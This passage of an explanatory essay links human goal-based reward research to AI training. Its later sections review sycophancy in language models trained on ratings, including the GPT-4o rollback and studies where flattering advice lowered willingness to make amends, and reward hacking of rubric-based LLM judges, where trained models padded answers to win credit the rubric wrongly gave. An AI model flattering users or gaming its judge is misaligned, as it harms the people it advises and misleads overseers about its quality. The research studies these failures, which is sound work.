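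The critic and setpoint proposals are partly compatible, because a critic can learn from R as it would from any other reward signal. It does so in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The proposals differ over whether an abstract goal must have led to other rewards before it has value, or whether adopting it is enough.

### Rewards that exist only because of a goal

If adopting a goal is enough to make an outcome rewarding, people should be able to learn from an outcome that has never led to anything good. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes*. Before each trial, people saw two abstract images, one of which was that trial's goal. They then responded to a stimulus and received one of the two images as feedback instead of points. Even goal images that people had seen only once acquired value and contributed to the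 brain's signals for learning value, as Molinaro and Collins (2023) report in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*.

A critic that learns only from repeated pairings can't explain this, because each image was new. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) closely replicated the result but also found that people learned less well from such images than from points, even though they were excellent at recognising which image was the goal.

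In most studies of choice, people pick what they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from goal fit in two studies of 30 people each. Participants rated consumer products and then saw them in sets of four. In some blocks they chose the product they most wanted, and in others the one they least wanted.

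Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, which seemed to show that the prospect of reward speeds people up. Frömer and colleagues found the same when people chose the best product. When people chose the worst, better sets of products slowed them down by about as much. In a follow-up study where participants received one of the products they had chosen, speed again depended on how well the options fitted the goal.

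The second study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Researchers usually associate reward with a network consisting of the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low down behind the forehead. In this study, activity in the network increased with how much better the chosen product fitted the goal than the others did, not with how much more rewarding it was.

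But the same network also responded to how rewarding the whole set was, whichever goal people had, so the brain seems to register both reward and fit with the goal. How much people liked a set depended on its reward, not its fit with the goal. Frömer and colleagues also note that people feel confident when they choose an option that clearly fits the goal, and that some of the activity they measured might reflect this good feeling instead of a calculation of value.

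Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, got similar results with a more imaginative task. They asked 30 people to picture themselves stranded on a desert island and to rate how useful 120 objects would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. When people later lay in the scanner and chose between objects, their ratings for the current goal predicted their choices, but their ratings for the other goal and their estimates of the objects' prices did not. Activity in the vmPFC showed the same pattern. People could switch goals repeatedly, even though they had probably never learned from experience how well a chair works as an anchor.

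### When success outweighs the payoff

A person who is rewarded for reaching goals may come to overvalue whatever was the best choice at the time. Molinaro and Collins model the experienced reward in their 2023 paper as a mixture:

reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

Success is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. In the standard model used for comparison, people rescale each payoff by the lowest and highest payoffs in its set.

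In an experiment to tell the models apart, 50 people saw two sets of three symbols, which paid about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. The middle symbol often appeared with only the low one in the first set, where it was the best choice, and with only the high one in the second, where it wasn't. Rescaling gives both middle symbols the same value, since (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5. With 50 points counted as 0.5 and ω set to 0.46, its average fitted value, the mixture model gives the middle symbol 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 when it is the best choice and 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 when it isn't.

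When people later chose between the two middle symbols, 76% of the time they picked the one that had often been the best choice. They also estimated its payoff at about 56 points and the other's at about 39, although they had seen the payoff of every available symbol on every trial. A second sample of 55 people showed the same preference, as did a control experiment. In an older data set of 60 people, however, the comparison slightly favored rescaling over the mixture model.

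Context can even lead people to choose the worse of two options. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed data from 800 people who had learned about options in pairs. One option paid 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, but was the worse of its pair. Another paid 1 point three quarters of the time, an average of 0.75, and was the better of its pair. When offered both, people chose the first only 42% of the time. Both models can explain this result. In the mixture model, people still associate an option with having succeeded when they later see it in a different pair.

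Advice may go wrong in the same way. An adviser who has often steered people to the least bad of several poor jobs could come to think highly of such jobs and recommend them to people who have better choices.

### Several goals at once

The setpoint account also predicts that people will favor whichever goal is furthest behind. *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having people in a scanner fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. On each trial they could choose between different numbers of the two animals. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units.

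People gave about equal weight to the size of each offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in the vmPFC reflected how far a choice corrected the imbalance, not how many animals it added. A region further back, in the anterior cingulate cortex, tracked the imbalance itself.

This result is what we would expect if the brain computes R. But participants were paid according to the lower of their lion and elephant totals, so anyone who wanted money also had a reason to correct the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge a related weakness, that lions and elephants both turned into money. Friendship and income don't convert into each other as easily, and people aren't paid according to whichever is lower.

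### Commitment to a goal

A goal can be hard to give up when progress toward it is itself rewarding. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues asked 30 people to fill fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind, and people earned a reward only when it was full. The amount of each kind on offer changed from trial to trial, sometimes drastically. To switch to another kind, people had to empty the net first.

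Holton and colleagues compared people's decisions with those of a model that simulated how the offers might develop and chose whichever kind would probably fill the net fastest. People stuck with their current catch for longer than the model did. As the net filled, they became more reluctant to switch, and a sudden abundance of another kind lost its influence faster than a collapse in the current one. So people could still notice that their goal was going badly, but they paid less and less attention to the alternatives.

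A separate memory task supports this reading. People saw the three symbols flash on a screen and had to say where each had been. They remembered the symbol of their current catch best, even though the task had no effect on later offers. People with a stronger memory bias also tended to be more reluctant to switch (a correlation of 0.50).

In the scanner, vmPFC activity tracked progress both during and between decisions, and people with stronger tracking persisted more. To test whether the region causes persistence, Holton and colleagues gave the task to 23 patients with brain damage. Damage to part of the vmPFC was associated with less persistence, and patients with this damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and no more slowly than healthy people of the same age. However, that comparison includes only five patients with this damage. Holton and colleagues also think commitment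 is probably beneficial outside the laboratory, where constantly reconsidering a goal takes effort and causes distraction.

Helping the man back into his old line of work risks becoming a goal of its own for the friend. With every application they finish, she may find it harder to notice that he would be happier doing something else.

### Simple rules for complicated goals

Keeping a goal in mind takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. In a 2025 experimental study, Molinaro and Collins propose that people save space by compressing a goal into a simple rule for recognising success. In their chess example, a beginner might hold a specific winning position in mind, then replace it with a rule such as "control the center squares", and eventually apply the rule without thinking.

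In the first experiment, 54 people learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. The feedback was again a goal image or a non-goal image, and each block used one to four such pairs. People learned less well as the number of pairs rose, although each trial required them to remember only one.

More pairs could have caused more confusion, so the second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images constant. The images were shapes that varied in form, color and filling. In some blocks one feature identified every goal image (for example, all of them were filled in), while in others people had to consider all three features. They learned better when one feature was enough, though nobody had told them to look for a rule. People who recognized goal images faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, which fits the idea that an easier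 rule leaves more capacity for learning. This is a correlation, so it can't show that faster recognition caused the better learning.

In these experiments the short rule was exactly right, so people lost nothing by using it. A short rule for being a good friend, such as "he should feel better when I leave", would be right only some of the time. Molinaro and Collins similarly connect this to what philosophers call *value capture*, in which people drift from rich values towards the simple metrics meant to represent them. They haven't yet tested whether rules that leave something out lead people to misjudge new outcomes. If such rules do, people would be creating proxies in their own heads, without anyone imposing a score on them.

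### Pleasures that meet no need

Theories that explain motivation by needs lost support in the twentieth century because animals also work for pleasures that meet no need. They keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that, because digestion is slow, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce a need, and treats that estimate as the reward. Saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like sugar. This also explains why, in one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, even though both reduced their thirst.

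This fixes the theory by making the reward depend on an estimate of progress. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their proof holds only if the estimate is unbiased. If the friend misreads the man's face and thanks, her brain will likewise reward her for progress she hasn't made. She could also feel successful by lowering her idea of what a good friend does, since that shortens the distance too.

Other pleasures don't look like errors of estimation. Juechems and Summerfield mention buying shoes on impulse and lingering at a party after one's social duties are done, and accept that liking alone drives some behavior. Money is also hard to explain with setpoints, because people often still want more as they get richer. But they cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even when customers were plentiful. So some people have a setpoint for daily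 income, whether or not they have one for wealth.

### Where setpoints come from

A more serious objection is that the goal-based view is circular. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a student who decides to become a lawyer. She could not calculate and compare the expected rewards of every possible career. Once she adopts the goal, she only has to judge whether each step, such as studying tonight instead of going out, brings her closer to it. The goal explains why she studies, but not why she chose law over medicine.

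The reward of making progress towards a goal can't explain why someone chooses law, because any goal offers that reward. Ignoring discounting, a goal ten steps away yields a total reward of 10, whether it is a law degree or a collection of ten thousand bottle tops. An agent that chose goals to maximise this reward would have no reason to prefer worthwhile goals to worthless ones.

Hunger and thirst pose no puzzle because their setpoints can safely be assumed to be innate. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that complex goals might grow out of such needs. If so, the student may want to be a lawyer because lawyers earn a living. A critic could value each goal by estimating how much reward it will eventually bring, and progress towards the chosen goal would then guide the smaller steps. This avoids the circularity, but it makes law only a means to food and shelter, so it has the same difficulty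 with love and science that nativism has.

Goals may acquire a value of their own through use. In another of their experiments, Molinaro and Collins kept the same goal images throughout the task. People were indifferent to the images at first but gradually came to prefer the goal images to the others. The preference began with an instruction rather than a need. A student who enters law to please her parents might similarly come to care about law itself.

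Instructions can't be the whole answer, because someone has to choose them. In all these experiments with people, the experimenter chose the goal, such as looking for a certain image, choosing the worst product or filling a net. The results show that once a person has adopted a goal, it can change what their brain treats as rewarding. They provide no evidence about why the woman wants to be a good friend without being told to.

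## Other people's approval as the signal for social goals

One possible answer is that other people's approval feels good to her, and being a good friend earns it. She can also observe approval, unlike the man's welfare, so it can serve as the reward signal for a social goal. Companies use approval similarly when they train language models on people's ratings.

### Praise and money in the brain

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they received money and praise. In the first session, participants picked cards worth 0, 30 or 60 yen, but the experimenters had secretly fixed their winnings. Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that other people would judge them. In the second session, they saw their own photograph next to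 words that supposedly gave those people's impressions, but every participant saw the same words. Money and a good reputation both activated the striatum, in overlapping areas.

The same neurons might respond to both rewards, or two separate groups of neurons might lie too close together for the scanner to tell apart. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, reanalysed the scans by comparing the fine pattern of activity in each area. In the left caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, the patterns for high praise and large winnings were slightly similar, with an average correlation of 0.069. A program trained on this area's patterns to tell large winnings from none could also tell high praise from none 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The left putamen, which had also responded to both rewards, showed no significant similarity.

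Wake and Izuma conclude that a small group of neurons probably responds to both approval and money. They cite a study of monkeys in which only 6% of striatal neurons carried information about both juice and pictures of other monkeys. So the brain seems to process approval partly the way it processes money. This doesn't show that people are born wanting approval, since they learn to want money.

### Learning what to want from other people

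People might learn to value praise because it comes with other good things, such as food and comfort from a parent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that money, good grades and phrases like "This is very good" are especially powerful because each comes with many kinds of reward. Rigoli reports that experiments support this idea modestly at best.

Whatever its origin, approval could give value to other things. In one of Rigoli's examples, a person earns approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. They come to value each of these for its own sake, then infer that they care about respecting tradition and start applying that goal to new situations. This would explain how someone acquires an abstract goal that no one rewarded directly. Rigoli calls this account speculative, because experiments on this kind of learning have used lights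 and sounds instead of ideas. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval began to spread norms early in human history by acting as reward and punishment.

People may also adopt a goal just by watching others pursue it. Rigoli's best evidence is a study of children aged three to five. Getting a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance at first. It did after they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want the discs for themselves, because they had never received anything else with the discs. But they might have taken the discs as a sign that an adult was pleased.

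Approval could also explain some results in other studies of imitation. In one, people chose for a partner between a small sum soon and a larger sum later, and learned after each choice what the partner would have preferred. When they next chose for themselves, their preferences had shifted towards the partner's. They may have adopted the partner's preferences, or the feedback may have worked as approval and disapproval of their original ones.

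### An innate reward for approval

Steven Byrnes proposes in *Social drives 2* that people are born with an "approval reward", which arises mainly when another person has good or bad feelings while thinking about you or dealing with you. Byrnes suggests that a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also handle drives such as hunger, turns those feelings into reward.

The strength of the reward depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how physically aroused the encounter makes you. A friend's displeasure hurts, while an enemy's may even feel good. Arousal reflects how much seems to be at stake. Approval therefore matters most when it comes from friends and from people you admire.

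Through ordinary learning, people discover that others react well when they help, are likeable and follow the group's norms, so they come to want all three. Byrnes attributes credit-seeking, status-seeking and norm-following to this one reward. At its best, it makes people want to help, but it can also lead them to hide problems, sugar-coat bad news and flatter.

Byrnes argues against the simpler theory that people are born wanting status, because status is too abstract for genes to specify. The brain learns its concepts from scratch, so an innate circuit has no way to recognize the pattern of activity that means "Jun just told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute". The circuit needs a cruder trigger, such as the jolt of arousal that comes with eye contact. Byrnes admits that a theory that people always seek prestige would predict much the same behavior. The two theories differ in cases where people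 stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

Byrnes attributes such cases to imagined approval. Picturing a friend's pleasure gives a faint version of the reward, and because this is quick and easy, people may do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. Byrnes gets an urge to reread one of his own essays after someone important to him compliments it. He thinks the pleasure comes from imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

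This could also restrain the woman when she is alone. If she could read the man's private messages without his ever knowing, the idea of doing so would still feel bad because it resembles occasions when a friend caught her doing something wrong. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear. He thinks the effect may be very small, and is confident of it only in the short term.

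Imagined approval may influence which desires people regard as their own. Someone who likes both walking and reading, and whose friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, will tend to see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. If their friends had the opposite opinions, it would be the other way round. If Byrnes is right, people who ask themselves what kind of friend they want to be are partly asking what their friends would admire.

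### Objections to the approval reward

Byrnes's proposal is a hypothesis, and as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would register friends and enemies. The scans of the striatum can't show whether he is right, because they would look the same if people had learned to value approval.

One reader objected that the theory doesn't explain how people started punishing each other for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, which requires having seen such punishments before. Byrnes replied that people naturally get angry with anyone who makes their life worse, such as a sister who argues for sushi when they want pizza. Once everyone has learned that people get angry when they dislike what someone is doing, getting angry at a liar can show that one values honesty. The reader found this plausible,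 provided that Byrnes can explain how the brain decides who is an enemy.

Another reader complained that Byrnes uses the approval reward to explain even saving up for a car, and couldn't see what it predicts that rival theories don't. This is a serious weakness, because if real approval, imagined approval and the approval of people one admires from afar all count, it is hard to think of behavior that would refute the theory.

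The approval reward may also fail in AI systems. A reader pointed out that people can't edit their own minds and have trouble fooling others for long, whereas an AI might be able to do both. Byrnes shares this concern and imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot seems to be following the rules. He expects that the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than take pride in following them.

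Unlike this robot, language models start by imitating human writing, so they may pick up some of people's concern for what others think. Researchers disagree about whether that concern will last as the models become more capable.

### Training on human ratings

A model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer commonly does so by giving each answer a score, r:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

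Suppose answers A and B are equally useful, but A agrees with the user and raters pick it 55% of the time. Their scores then differ by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. Training the language model on these scores usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for departing from its earlier behavior. The best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e<sup>0.2/β</sup>. With β = 0.1, that is about 7.4, so the raters' 55% preference leads a model that used to choose A half the time to choose it 88% of the time.

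*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, and that models predicting people's choices often score such answers higher too. This can happen even when raters aren't vain, because someone who holds a mistaken view will sincerely think an answer confirming it is more accurate.

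OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

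### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rate advice highly even when it makes them less willing to mend a relationship. They first measured how common such advice was by giving 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models told the writer they weren't at fault 51% of the time.

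In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues set up one version of the AI to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another not to. The table compares the people who got sycophantic advice with those who did not.

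| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings would reward advice that made people less inclined to apologise or change their behavior.

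The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people became less willing to make amends.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. It is also unclear whether everyone should have apologised. In the first experiment, the forum had at least judged the writer to be in the wrong, although Cheng and colleagues note that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms. In the second, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

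### Where sycophancy comes from

If ratings are the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply when a model starts to train on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and then from pairs of better and worse answers. Two of the models also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

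Yang and colleagues used three tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it sides with an opinion that the user has stated. The third combines several signs of sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating users' feelings and avoiding direct guidance. These are the scores, in percent, for a model called OLMo 3:

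| Training completed | Gives up correct answers | Sides with the user's opinion | Sycophancy in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 78.4 | 71.6 | 52.9 |
| Example answers | 60.5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Preferred answers | 63.8 | 81.8 | 87.9 |
| Checkable rewards | 67.9 | 93.5 | 86.8 |

The biggest rise in sycophantic advice came from the example answers, before any training on preferences. The other two models showed the same pattern. Across all three models and tests, training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

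Yang and colleagues also looked in each finished model for a pattern of activity that goes with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In all three models, the four datasets that produced it most strongly were collections of example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the sycophancy.

These results are good evidence that fixing the ratings alone won't remove sycophancy, but they don't show that ratings are harmless. The three models learned from published sets of preferred answers, whereas OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT's users. The example answers may also reflect people's approval, since somebody had to decide that they were good.

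Measured rates of sycophancy depend on how researchers test for it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that sycophancy scores change substantially when users phrase something as a question instead of an assertion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews early research in which larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, so a larger model isn't necessarily less sycophantic.

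### When approval is a good guide

Approval is most informative when it comes from the people whose welfare is the goal. When someone asks an AI for advice about a quarrel, only the user rates the advice, so a sycophantic adviser could please all its users while making things worse for everyone they had argued with.

People can also get more approval without behaving any better, by influencing who gives it. Byrnes observes that powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers, and that even someone who is normally frank feels a strong pull to please a person they admire. People with less power can avoid friends who disapprove of them.

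The people who approve also have to be able to see what matters. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, for example, couldn't check what the assistant claimed about a television. The man knows whether his friend listens to him, so his thanks are good evidence of that, but he can't tell whether her changes to his job application will put employers off.

The person seeking approval can misread it too. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult says twice that he doesn't care about the game, but the boy beams and thanks him for watching. Byrnes's explanation is that people tend to assume others feel the way they would, especially people who are young or don't pay much attention to others.

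A rating at the end of a conversation can only reflect how good the advice seemed at the time. Asking later, as Liang and colleagues did for their second assistant, helps only if the rater finds out what happened. A man who decides, on an AI's advice, not to apologise to his brother may never learn that his brother was ready to forgive him, so he might still rate the advice highly a year later.

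## Judges and rubrics in place of a measured payoff

An AI company can have one AI model score the answers another writes during training, because it can't wait a year to find out whether each answer helped or pay people to rate every one. A *judge* is a person or model whose assessment of an output serves as the output's score.

### From an answer to a number

The simplest method is a direct score. The judge reads the question and the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight:

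score = Σ w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub> / Σ w<sub>k</sub>

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of item k, and s<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Researchers disagree about whether direct scores or pairwise choices are better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features that a judge favors flipped about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of direct scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges picked winners between answers that they scored almost identically, and often chose differently when asked again. By contrast, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that a single judge could reliably tell 12 AI systems apart by comparing each with the same baseline on 24 questions, provided that it saw every pair in both orders, since being shown first gave an answer an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. Both sides can be right, because a judge can be consistent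 and still prefer the wrong things. For training, resistance to irrelevant features matters more than consistency, since the model will learn to produce whatever the judge favors.

A judge choosing between two options can also be right by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with critiques written by people and found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed reasons. In one example, a judge compares two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The judge prefers the upbeat message because it is more likely to lift his spirits, but the human critic objects that it minimises his pain.

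### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for headaches on most days. The rubric below has four items. Its weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for mistakes to avoid.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
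| Explains that frequent painkillers can cause headaches | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting more than the dose on the packet | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Answer A is short and sound, and scores 2.6 / 2.9 ≈ 0.90. Answer B adds the diary but says it's fine to take aspirin as well on bad days, which raises the risk of bleeding. No rubric item mentions aspirin, so a judge who applies the rubric perfectly gives B full marks.

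Answer C says only that painkillers "can have side effects". A careful judge gives it 0.66, but a lenient one might accept this as close enough to the first item and give it 1.00. Training would then move the model away from A towards a worse answer, this time because of the judge, not the rubric.

### What rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on a reference answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of scoring each criterion separately for a weighted sum.

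This version did better than training on direct scores without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, direct scoring led to a result of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting with a good answer. But a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer still led to 32.0%, which is encouraging for goals where nobody can supply one.

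The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the main results. A model that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would have done well on the test too. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence of real improvement because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Gunjal and two of the same co-authors, later tested how far a model can exploit a judge like this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the answers with a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel used the same rubrics but played no part in training,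 so any difference between its scores and the training judge's came from how they applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
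| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the apparent new progress was false. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Training larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same judge produced a similar rise in false credit.

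HealthBench, graded by a different model, showed the same pattern. With the weaker judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the rubric item had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or left it out. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weaker of the two judges made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges.

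The panel isn't ground truth either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 on medicine and 75 on science. Because these differences are modest, a test on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to how badly a judge will do once a model has been optimized for hundreds of steps toward answers the judge overrates.

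They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. At each stage, they had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing it. This likelihood closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same time, so a company could use it to decide when to stop training. But it wouldn't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures how close the model has come to answers written to fit that rubric.

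### Gaps in the rubric

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

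| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that it's easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In a sample of 12,956 rubric items, 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to items that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they satisfied fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

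Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false stayed about the same when answers satisfied more of the items about content. The panel's instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. That's a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it may also have exaggerated the decline.

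A stronger judge helped here too, reducing the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. It didn't remove the fall, because even a perfect judge can't deduct marks for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that they ran each setup only once and haven't shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

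Adding more warnings to the rubric may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the items that described mistakes to avoid, their model still scored 37.2%. They suggest that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. A rubric for comforting a friend would have the same problem. "Acknowledges his feelings" and "offers practical help" are easy to write down, but there are too many ways to be tactless to list them all.

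### Changing the rubric during training

A model can learn a trick more easily if it works every time. Opening every answer with a bulleted summary, for example, will satisfy an item like "well-organized" whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric items at each training step. They still scored all the answers to a given question on the same items, so the scores remained comparable.

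Without this change, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model rose to 72% on a set of hard medical questions, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Leaving out half the rubric items raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. Giving more weight to the items that best distinguished between answers made the results worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those items.

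Others try to fix the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the main weakness is at the top of the scale, where scores fail to separate excellent answers from merely great ones.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves:

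training score = clean score + α × b

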